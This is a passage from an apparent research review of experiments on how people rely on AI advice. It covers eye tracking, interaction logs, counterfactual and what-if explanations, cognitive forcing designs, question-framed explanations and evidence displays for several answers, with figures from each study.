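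People who spent longer on their first choice were less likely to give it up. Spillner and colleagues suggest that these people had become attached to their choice, though they may have had better reasons for it. Time spent on the second decision had no clear effect.

Overall, people switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, which gives a d' of about 0.36, close to the figure from Berger's pooled data. Text seems to have persuaded people with no experience of AI without helping them tell right advice from wrong. They switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong (d' of about 0.1). For people with experience of AI, the figures were 51% and 37%. The researchers did not statistically test the difference between the two groups, and the inexperienced group may have been small.

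These times can't show whether a participant who spends 15 seconds on a text is weighing both outcomes or only reading to the end.

### Eye movements, clicks and thinking aloud

Eye tracking shows what people look at while they consider AI advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) fitted 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers who draw up shift plans, with eye-tracking glasses and asked them to think aloud. An AI suggested six changes to a plan for 22 fictitious nurses, such as giving one of them a day off, and the participants accepted or declined each change. They did this once with no reasons given and once with a short reason under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

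When the advice came with reasons, the median share of viewing time that people spent on it rose from 19% to 24%, and the share they spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%. They accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions with or without reasons, and their confidence hardly changed.

A manager would use the shift plan to find an alternative, such as another nurse who could take the day off. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye. This could be efficient, or it could mean that people checked less than they should have. The experiment can't show which, because the suggestions had no right or wrong answers to score. People also automatically spend some time looking at extra text, which lowers the share left for everything else. Average time on the plan fell from 124 seconds to 104, but the researchers found no reliable change in absolute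 times.

People can look at a display without understanding it, and eye tracking alone would not detect this. In another part of the study, the same people saw forecasts of how much care patients would need, with a shaded band that was wider when the forecast was less certain. When asked to pick out the days with the most certain forecasts, they were right about only 41% of the days they named, on average.

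The design of a task also affects what people look at. Before their main experiment on fact-checking, Warren and colleagues had three people think aloud while judging whether claims were true. They often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers wanted participants to engage with the AI, so they added a time limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Two more people then tried the revised task and paid more attention to the AI. Five people are too few to estimate how common either behavior is. But the pretest suggests that the design of some experiments draws attention to the advice, and that people who have the evidence and plenty of time may judge the claim itself rather than the AI's answer.

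Researchers can also log what people do on a computer, which doesn't require special glasses. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. They planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies and measured how many ended up in people's final work.

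People who let few errors through usually read the task carefully at the start and edited text after pasting it. People who let many through often skipped that first reading, copied whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot's replies. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question but still accepted the false information. This makes it harder to treat follow-up questions as a sign of thought, because someone who asks the same chatbot for reassurance has doubts but hasn't necessarily looked for another answer. Follow-up questions were used as such a sign in Kim's experiment, where explanations made people less inclined to ask them.

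People who read the task closely may also have known more about it, so the association in the logs may not mean that careful reading protected them. Editing a pasted paragraph requires looking at it, but a person can improve the wording of a false claim without doubting the claim.

### Choosing not to see an explanation

In all these studies, the explanations were already on the screen. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants could choose whether to see one. They acted as loan officers for a private US lender and considered pairs of unemployed applicants for real $10,000 loans. An AI had rated one applicant in each pair low risk and the other high risk. The 2,512 participants could follow the AI's recommendation or override it and treat the two applicants alike (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*).

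Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see an AI's risk rating for a loan, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar only if the loan was repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the rating but less willing to see the explanation. Altiorem's summary of the paper, *Preference for explainable AI*, puts the difference in avoidance of the explanation at 8.8 percentage points.

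The explanation could reveal that the AI had marked applicants down for being female or not white. People who learned this were more likely to override the recommendation, even though following it would have earned the most money. Altiorem reports that the share who treated both applicants equally rose by 7.4 percentage points. Chan therefore interprets the avoidance as willful ignorance, because someone who doesn't know about the bias can follow a profitable recommendation with a clear conscience. The gap between the two pay groups faded when the researchers presented the explanation as purely financial or hid the applicants' race and gender, which supports this interpretation.

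But willful ignorance can't account for most of the unread explanations, because many people with a fixed bonus skipped them too, even though they had no money at stake. Some may not have been curious, or may not have expected the explanation to help.

A second experiment by Chan suggests that people are bad at judging when an explanation would help. The AI had rated a borrower as high risk, and the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the reason for the rating. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate, which does not suggest risk.

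This information should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now discount the high rating, but only if the gap had caused it. Instead, the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning. Participants apparently didn't ask themselves what they would do in response to each possible explanation, which is much the same as asking what would change the verdict.

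Asking for an explanation doesn't show how carefully someone will read it. Chan's main experiment also concerns fairness more than accuracy. People who overrode the AI were mostly objecting to how it had reached its rating and may still have believed the rating was correct.

### Naming an alternative

Asking people is the most direct way to learn whether they have another answer in mind. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Agentic Path Maps*, with 48 people who knew some statistics. An AI system analysed data on two questions, one of which was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Each question had at least nine defensible analyses, which differed in the statistical model or in the other factors they took into account. Some analyses found a positive effect and others a negative one.

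For one question, participants saw a single analysis, which the researchers had chosen because its result was the highest or lowest. Participants could click on each of the AI's decisions to read the reason for it. For the other question, they saw three or nine analyses side by side, also with reasons.

Afterwards, participants said what they would try next. Only six named a specific alternative, such as a different model or another factor to consider. Ten more said in general terms that they would change the model or the factors, and the other 32 did neither. One participant wanted to try other approaches but couldn't think of any because they had grown rusty on the methods.

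This result may mean that people didn't question the AI's choices, or that they questioned them but didn't know enough to propose a replacement. The wording of the question also matters, because someone asked about next steps may not mention an alternative they considered and rejected. But people had access to reasons for each choice throughout, and the reasons evidently didn't lead them to think of many specific alternatives.

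Participants also stated their beliefs about each question before and after they saw the analyses. From these, the researchers calculated how much weight people gave to an extreme result:

weight = (final belief − initial belief) / (AI's result − initial belief)

The weight someone gives a result is how far they move toward it, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given it a weight of 0.6. When people saw several analyses instead of one, the weight was about 0.28 lower and they spent over two minutes longer on the display.

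Part of this difference is almost automatic, since anyone who averages several numbers will end up further from the extreme one. When people described their reasoning, seven said the conflicting results had made them less certain, five moved towards the middle result, four looked for the one correct analysis, and one chose the analysis that best matched what they already believed. So even people who see the alternatives may use them to confirm a first opinion.

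### How often people follow wrong answers from a chatbot

Two large sets of experiments from 2026 measured how readily people accept wrong answers from AI. Both compared people with and without access to AI, so they provide a baseline for uncritical acceptance but do not test the effect of explanations.

Shaw and Nave, who treat AI as a third system of thinking, ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Participants answered seven puzzles in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is five. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot that randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

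In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. They followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without AI got 46% of the puzzles right. People with AI got 71% right when the chatbot was set to answer correctly and 32% when it was set to answer wrongly, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. They were about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale than people without AI, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

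The 80% figure probably overstates how many people gave up their own judgement, because many of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people often reach by themselves, and more than half of the answers from people without AI were wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made them less accurate but didn't clearly change how selectively they followed the chatbot. In the third, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The d' and c values below are calculated from the shares of advice that people followed.

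| Third experiment | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

People with payment and feedback followed more right answers and far fewer wrong ones, so they became much better at telling the two apart. Much of the earlier acceptance therefore did not come from an inability to do so. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement, but feedback alone could have had a large effect, since it soon reveals that the chatbot is unreliable.

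Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer in 20% of cases, and rejected it but were still wrong in 7%. A count of correct decisions would miss that people in the 7% of cases also had another answer in mind. People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them somewhat less often. In Danry's experiment, by contrast, reflective people were not clearly safer from deceptive explanations.

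Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used "I don't know" as their main outcome, which Shaw and Nave did not count as an outcome. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

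| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, people saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it. In the last, it appeared automatically, and the effect was about the same. With no money at stake, people with AI answered 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for people without it. So some people relied on the AI for questions they would have got right on their own. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

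When money was at stake, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for writing "I don't know". Answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than even chance of being right. In the second experiment, people with AI got 17% of questions right and 81% wrong and declined 2%, losing an average of about 6.4 cents per question. People without AI lost about 1.3 cents per question, while declining all six questions would have avoided any loss.

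The stakes made people ask for the AI's answer less often and give more right answers. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on how often people declined to answer, but they found no sign of this in the three experiments that tested it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. It looks more reasonable from the participants' side, since people who know that chatbots usually answer factual questions well have some reason to treat a chatbot's reply as evidence, and the participants couldn't easily tell that these questions were exceptions. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the AI is usually right. Fewer such answers might be an improvement under those conditions.

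The "I don't know" figures are also an imperfect measure of thought, because they include blank answers and random typing as well as honest admissions of not knowing. The near disappearance of such answers is more informative, because it suggests that few people still treated the question as open once the AI had given an answer.

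## Experiments with counterfactual and what-if explanations

In Grunde-McLaughlin's experiment, only six of 48 people named a specific alternative to the AI's analysis. A counterfactual explanation gives people an alternative, such as the loan being approved if debt payments were below $1,400 a month. It should therefore be the kind of explanation most likely to prompt hypothetical thinking.

### How software finds a counterfactual

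Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, write the search for the smallest change that flips the output as

minimise ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C · θ(x′, x)

Here x is the original file, x′ is an altered version of it, h is the AI model, and y′ is the target answer. The first term, ℓ, penalizes altered versions that don't produce that answer. The second term, θ, measures how far the altered version is from the original, and C sets the weight of that distance. The software keeps the version with the lowest total.

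Suppose that either of two changes would turn "reject" into "approve" for the loan applicant. One lowers his debt payments by $400 a month, to just under $1,400. The other lowers the loan by $4,000, to $14,000. Both produce the desired answer, so the penalty is zero and only the distance matters. But a dollar of monthly payments isn't comparable with a dollar of loan, so the designer has to put them on a common scale. One way is to divide each change by the amount that feature typically varies between applicants. If debt payments typically vary by $500, the result depends on the figure for loans:

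| Change that leads to approval | Distance if loans vary by $8,000 | Distance if loans vary by $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments $400 lower | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loan $4,000 smaller | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With the first scale, the officer learns that the system would have approved a smaller loan. She may ask the applicant whether he could manage with $14,000, and she has no particular reason to look at his existing debts. With the second scale, she reads about his debt payments and may notice that his car loan ends in three weeks. Both statements are true, but a scaling decision she never sees determines which alternative she considers.

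The smallest change on such a scale may not be the easiest to make. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) studied 41 people in credit scenarios and warned that users may judge the effort of a change differently from the designer. Designers also rule out some changes. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on house prices and did not let the search change a house's postcode or shrink its living area below 30 square metres.

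A counterfactual also doesn't show what else influenced the answer. Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, give the example of an applicant who learns that a higher income would have made him creditworthy, but not whether his skin colour also counted against him. They propose showing a hypothetical case in which irrelevant features change as much as possible but the AI's answer stays the same. In their test with 113 people and an imaginary AI that detected forged documents, these explanations improved people's understanding of the AI.

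### Supplied counterfactuals and what-if tools

In these examples the system chooses the hypothetical, whereas a what-if tool lets the user choose it. The officer could, for example, enter payments of $1,350 and see whether the recommendation changes. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) treats the first kind of explanation as an answer to "how to be that" (what would have to change to get a different result) and the second as an answer to "what if" (what a particular change would do).

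Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, argues for tools that let people explore a problem and follow up their own worries and ideas, rather than tools that defend a conclusion the AI has already reached. But users have to think of a question first, so people who have no alternative in mind may get little from such a tool. What-if tools also help researchers, because they record which hypotheticals people try.

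### Predicting what the system will do

Many experiments have tested whether counterfactual explanations help people learn how a system behaves. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, had 127 people predict whether an app would judge drinkers to be over the legal limit for driving. For the first 40 drinkers, participants saw the app's answer after each prediction. One group also saw what change would have reversed the answer, such as drinking three units instead of five. Another group saw a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank five units. Everyone then judged 40 more drinkers without feedback or explanations.

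Across both parts, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. The gain from counterfactuals over neither was reliable but small, fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. Their lead over causal explanations could be due to chance. If that lead is real, it might come from an extra fact in the counterfactual, the app's answer for a different number of units, rather than from hypothetical thinking. People also trusted the app more with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, although they predicted its answers only slightly better, if at all.

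Kuhl and colleagues tested whether it matters if a counterfactual describes a better or a worse outcome. Their analysis covers 158 people who tried to grow a colony of imaginary aliens over 12 rounds by choosing plants to feed it. After every second round, some players saw a combination of plants similar to their own that would have worked better, some saw one that would have worked worse, and some saw one of each. The rest saw only their past choices.

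Players who saw better combinations did best, and those who saw both kinds came second. Players who saw only worse combinations did no better than those who saw no explanation. But a player could benefit from a better combination just by copying it in the next round. When Kuhl and colleagues asked which plants mattered, players who had seen better combinations scored 6.6 out of 10, those who had seen worse ones scored 5.2, and those who had seen none scored 6.7. The 6.7 may be too high, because many players in that group answered "I do not know" and the researchers left those answers out. Still, the results are better evidence that people can use a good suggestion than that they understood the system.

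Unlike the players, the loan officer can't simply copy "approve," because it is better for the applicant but may not be the right decision.

More recent work has tried counterfactuals that give a range of values instead of a single one. In Röber's experiment, 236 people saw an AI's estimates of house prices with no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, a single counterfactual or a range. The experiment had three parts:

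- For 20 houses, people saw the AI's estimate and gave their own. Only the group with ranges was reliably more accurate than the group with no explanation.
- For another 20 houses, people estimated both the price and what the AI would predict, before seeing its answer. No group did reliably better than another on either.
- For 30 more houses, people chose whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the AI. The group with ranges left it to the AI more often than the group with no explanation, except when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

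Direct comparisons between the three types of explanation showed no significant differences, although Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are clearly superior. People with ranges may have been more accurate in the first part simply because they stayed closer to the AI's estimate. That would explain why they had no advantage when the estimate was missing, and why they later handed more decisions to the AI. The experiment can't show whether they trusted the AI too much, because the researchers didn't vary its accuracy.

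For a language model, a what-if question can be an altered version of one it has already answered. For example, people might see a model's answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predict its answer for a sports car. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used altered versions of 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered. People predicted its new answers more accurately when they had seen its explanation of the original answer. Language models given the same task also predicted more accurately with explanations, by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. For these models, reasons written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning.

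This is some of the best evidence that explanations can improve people's understanding of a model, even though they may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. But the task was to predict the model's answer, whether right or wrong, not to decide whether to believe it.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, but points out that one could simply make the change and see what happens. In that sense, any chatbot can serve as a what-if tool. The officer can delete the late payments from the file, ask again, and see what the model does instead of relying on its description of itself. She still has to decide what to delete, whereas an explanation might draw her attention to a cause she hadn't considered.

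### Decisions when the AI is wrong

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) is the best-known evidence that counterfactuals reduce overreliance. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth, scored the movement, then saw an AI's score and could revise their own. Each person assessed eight cases with a chart of the three most important features and eight with the same chart plus counterfactuals. The AI was wrong in five of the eight cases in each set.

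In Lee and Chew's detailed counts, people who had counterfactuals rejected 39 more of the 85 wrong AI scores (46 percentage points), but also ten more of the 51 right ones (20 points). Lee and Chew report 21% less overreliance, but that figure is the net gain in correct decisions, 29 out of 136.

The net gain therefore depends on how often the AI was wrong. If the same changes occurred with a loan system that is right on 80 of every 100 applications, officers would reject about nine more wrong recommendations and 16 more right ones, so they would make fewer correct decisions overall. The larger change for wrong scores suggests that people became better at telling right scores from wrong ones, but a general loss of trust probably also played a part. On a scale of 100, people rated their trust in the AI at 74 without counterfactuals and 45 with them.

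Counterfactuals may have helped less than the counts suggest. Lee and Chew also compared people's final assessments with those they made before seeing the AI. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy score fell by 18 points with the chart alone and 14 with counterfactuals, while therapists' fell by 8.6 and 2.8. These differences of about four and six points are far smaller than the gap in the counts, much of which may therefore have existed before anyone saw an explanation, perhaps because some cases were easier than others.

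*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports a test of a what-if tool on a much larger scale, with 1,296 people recruited for each of three tasks. In two tasks, participants predicted whether defendants would break the law or their release terms. In the third, they identified people's professions from biographies. Some participants could change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see how the AI's prediction changed, while others saw only fixed highlights.

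Compared with highlights, the tool did not make people more accurate or reduce overreliance, but they found the AI's help more useful with it in the two tasks about defendants. It may also have drawn their attention to the wrong factors, perhaps because they could ask any question and used it to explore what they already suspected. In one of these tasks, people who had used the tool were more likely to name age as important to their decisions and less likely to name prior convictions. In the other, they more often named race and sex.

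In a pilot study, 15 students thought aloud as they worked, and they used such a tool in different ways. Some tried it only when prompted, while others played with it at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another used it on the first few cases to learn where the AI's answer changed, then stopped. The researchers added a demonstration video and a reminder before the main experiment, so that experiment doesn't show how often people would pose questions unprompted.

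In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) offered people assessing loan applications both counterfactual explanations, which showed the smallest change that would switch the AI's prediction, and what-if explanations, which showed the prediction for a profile the user had altered. The system also offered three other kinds of explanation. The 306 participants made a decision first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise. People relied on the AI too much with both a dashboard and a chat interface, and a chat run by language-model agents made this worse.

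He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. The system combined five kinds of explanation, so the result can't be attributed specifically to the what-if explanations. But it shows that access to them, even in conversation, is not enough to prevent overreliance.

### Being shown a hypothetical and reasoning with it

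Lee and Chew assumed that counterfactuals would make people review the AI's output more critically, but they did not measure whether this happened. People took 18 seconds longer per decision with counterfactuals, but this may only be because they had more text to read. One therapist said that the counterfactuals "provide a second view to help assessment", but a single comment can't show how common that experience was. Other studies used measures even less related to reasoning. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), for instance, compared counterfactual and causal explanations in smart homes by asking people which they preferred and how clear and useful they were.

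Warren, Keane and Byrne cite an eye-tracking study in which people looked at several pictures when they heard a counterfactual, but at only one when they heard a causal statement. This is the most direct evidence that understanding a counterfactual involves imagining more than one possibility.

However, it may be the wrong alternative for judging advice. An officer who reads about the $1,400 threshold may imagine the applicant with lower debts, yet still accept that the system is right about him as he is. To question the verdict, she has to imagine that he would repay the loan with his present debts. (Showing evidence for several answers at once is a more direct way to raise the possibility.)

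Hong and Roth came closest to measuring hypothetical reasoning, because every prediction was about an altered question and people had to explain how they reached it. But the researchers posed the hypotheticals, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would reason this way without being asked. Such reasoning also takes effort. Warren, Keane and Byrne describe an earlier study in which people were slower and less accurate when judging whether a change would alter a system's recommendation than when predicting the recommendation itself.

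These experiments offer little evidence that understanding a system leads to better decisions about its advice. Hong and Roth found that people predicted the AI better, and Lee and Chew tested decisions, but neither study tested both. Röber's participants made better estimates with ranges but didn't get better at predicting the AI. In He's experiment, most measures of understanding were strongly correlated with reliance, which is a problem when people already rely on the AI too much. Warren, Keane and Byrne cite an experiment with a simulated app for people with diabetes. Explanations that contrasted the app's advice with an alternative made people feel they understood it better, but they predicted its advice no more accurately and tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

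Researchers could run a better test using the two counterfactuals in the loan example. They could tell some officers about the smaller loan, tell others about the lower debt payments, and give a third group only the recommendation. They could then ask everyone what else might change the decision and whether the system could be wrong about this applicant. If officers given a counterfactual only repeated the change they had read, the counterfactual would have given them one alternative without prompting them to look for others. If they suggested more often than the third group that one of the late payments might be the bank's own mistake, the counterfactual would have led them to question the recommendation.

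## Experiments that ask people to weigh several answers

Because a counterfactual explanation may not lead people to question the AI's recommendation, some researchers have changed how people receive the advice. They hide the recommendation, delay it, turn the reasons into questions, or give evidence about each possible answer and let the person choose.

### Explanations with the recommendation left out

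People can learn from an explanation only if they take it in. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, therefore used learning as a sign that people had thought about what they read. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each answer depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up three times with different meals. One question measured what people already knew, the next sometimes came with AI help, and the last showed whether they had learned the fact. Gajos and Mamykina scored improvement as

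gain = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 50% right to 75% has made half of the possible improvement, so the gain is 0.5. (If people got worse, the formula divides the change by the first score instead.)

Each form of AI help had its own experiment, with 221 to 268 people. The last column gives the same people's gain on facts for which they had no AI help and were told only whether their answer was right.

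| AI help | Gain with the AI's help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards on facts without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms helped people choose the right meal at the time, but people learned from the AI only when it gave no recommendation. In that case, they learned about as much as when they answered alone and then saw the correct answer explained. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants gave the same result.

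More surprisingly, people learned nothing extra when they decided first, even though they had their own answer to compare with the AI's. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that participants may have accepted or rejected the recommended meal without working through the reason for it.

These results are good evidence that a recommendation can stop people from absorbing the explanation beside it. They are weaker evidence about whether people weigh alternatives. Someone who reads that avocados are high in fat can answer by finding the meal that contains avocado, without considering the other meal. The simulated AI was also always right, so the experiments could not measure overreliance. The version without a recommendation may also have drawn more attention to the explanation, because green arrows on the screen pointed to it instead of to the answer.

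### Waiting for advice or deciding before it

Cognitive forcing designs keep the AI's recommendation but make it harder to accept immediately. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended a swap and gave the estimated effect on carbohydrate and flavour. It picked the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time.

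Some people saw this explained recommendation immediately, with or without a note on the AI's confidence. Under the forcing designs, they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The results for picking the right ingredient were:

| | No AI | Explained recommendation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
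| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance. But on the cases the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI, and overall accuracy did not improve. When the researchers scored the whole decision, including the replacement, the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% was too small to distinguish from chance.

Overall accuracy stayed the same because forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explained advice and 67% with forcing. This gives a d' of about 0.2 for ordinary explained advice and 0.5 for forcing, so forcing made people somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong.

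Forcing seems to have made people a little more selective about when they followed the AI, as well as more independent of it. If they had simply answered as if they were alone on enough questions to raise their score from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong, their score when it was right would have fallen to about 57%, ten points below their actual score. These are rough estimates from rounded averages.

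None of the three designs did reliably better than the others. A 30-second wait seems to have worked about as well as committing to an answer, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people form their own hypothesis while they wait and then check the explanation against it, but this is a guess because they did not record what people were thinking. The button's effect is harder still to interpret, because someone who never clicks it gets no advice to overrely on.

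People rated forcing only slightly lower than ordinary explained advice, although dislike is its best-known drawback. On a five-point scale, their wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with ordinary explained advice, and their trust averaged 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was statistically significant. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but they found the task no more difficult. The paper's statement that people gave the worst ratings to the most effective designs rests largely on correlations. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong. That could be because trusting people follow more advice, whatever the design.

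Buçinca and colleagues also compared how much forcing helped people with a high and a low need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the whole decision from 2% to 11% among high scorers, but the rise from 3% to 6% among low scorers was not significant. Accuracy on the ingredient alone rose substantially in both groups, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The whole-decision results are modest evidence of unequal benefit, because a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other do not establish that the groups differ. Gajos and Mamykina found a direct difference when people received only explanations, with a learning gain of 0.39 for those with a high need for cognition and 0.26 for the rest.

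Forcing has also failed to reduce bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed especially among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give to language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

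### Partial explanations and questions

Another way to make people think is to give them only part of an explanation, so that they have to complete the reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two tests of this. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw an AI's proposed solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

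People followed the fewest wrong solutions with a full explanation, more with a partial one, and the most with none. If the missing part made people think harder, the extra thought helped them less than the missing information would have. This fits the verifiability account, since people can check a path or a correction, and a partial explanation gives them less to check. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, adds that people in this work engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to solve the problem themselves and otherwise relied on the AI, which fits the cost-benefit account.

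An AI can also phrase its explanation as a question. Suppose someone argues that a loan applicant will default because he has paid late twice. An AI giving an ordinary explanation might say that the argument is invalid because two late payments don't establish a future default. An AI using a question would instead ask, "If someone has paid late twice, does it follow that he will default?" The reader considers the same point but has to decide whether the argument is valid.

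*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared AI-generated questions with ordinary explanations by having about 200 people judge whether statements were logically valid. Those who saw questions identified flawed statements more accurately than those who saw explanations or had no AI help. They also had a stronger desire to check the statements against other information, which is a more direct measure of thinking than accuracy.

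Some of the gain could have come from suspicion, because readers who take any question as a sign of a flaw will also catch more flawed arguments. The AI also does the hardest part by picking out the weak step. If it asked about a sound step instead, readers might focus on the wrong part of the argument. In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends the technique from *AI-framed questioning*, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

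The choice of question matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the five contained planted errors. Before giving final feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, a second had to say how the result would differ if the AI changed an important step, a third had to do both, and a fourth was asked no questions.

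People who answered the what-if questions accepted the most faulty work, and people who looked for assumptions accepted the least. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither group differed reliably from people who were given no questions. Still, the result gives little reason to expect hypothetical questions to make people critical. Imagining a different plan may direct attention to what else the AI could have done, while readers can check an assumption such as "all the reviews are about the same product" against the material.

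In a second analysis in the same paper, which adjusted for the task and for people's traits, Ghosh and colleagues report the opposite result, that looking for assumptions lowered accuracy compared with no questions. This analysis also reverses which tasks were harder and associates open-minded thinking with worse performance. The simplest explanation is that it swapped the codes for right and wrong feedback. If so, it supports the first analysis, but the paper does not resolve the conflict, and the finding needs to be replicated.

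### A screen that gives evidence for every answer

Miller's proposed alternative, hypothesis-driven support, changes more than the timing. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a version for estimating whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price.

A participant might be asked to judge the price of an invented house that is well built and in a popular area, but old. She first sees six facts about the house, including its construction quality, age, location and number of fireplaces. The system has calculated which price range is most likely but does not show its answer. When she selects "high", a chart shows bars for the facts that support a high price, such as construction and location, and bars for those that count against it, such as age. She then selects "medium" and "low" in turn to see how the same six facts bear on each. Finally, she divides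 100 points among the three ranges according to how likely she thinks each one is.

The length of each bar is the weight of evidence:

weight = log [ P(fact if the answer is right) / P(fact if another answer is right) ]

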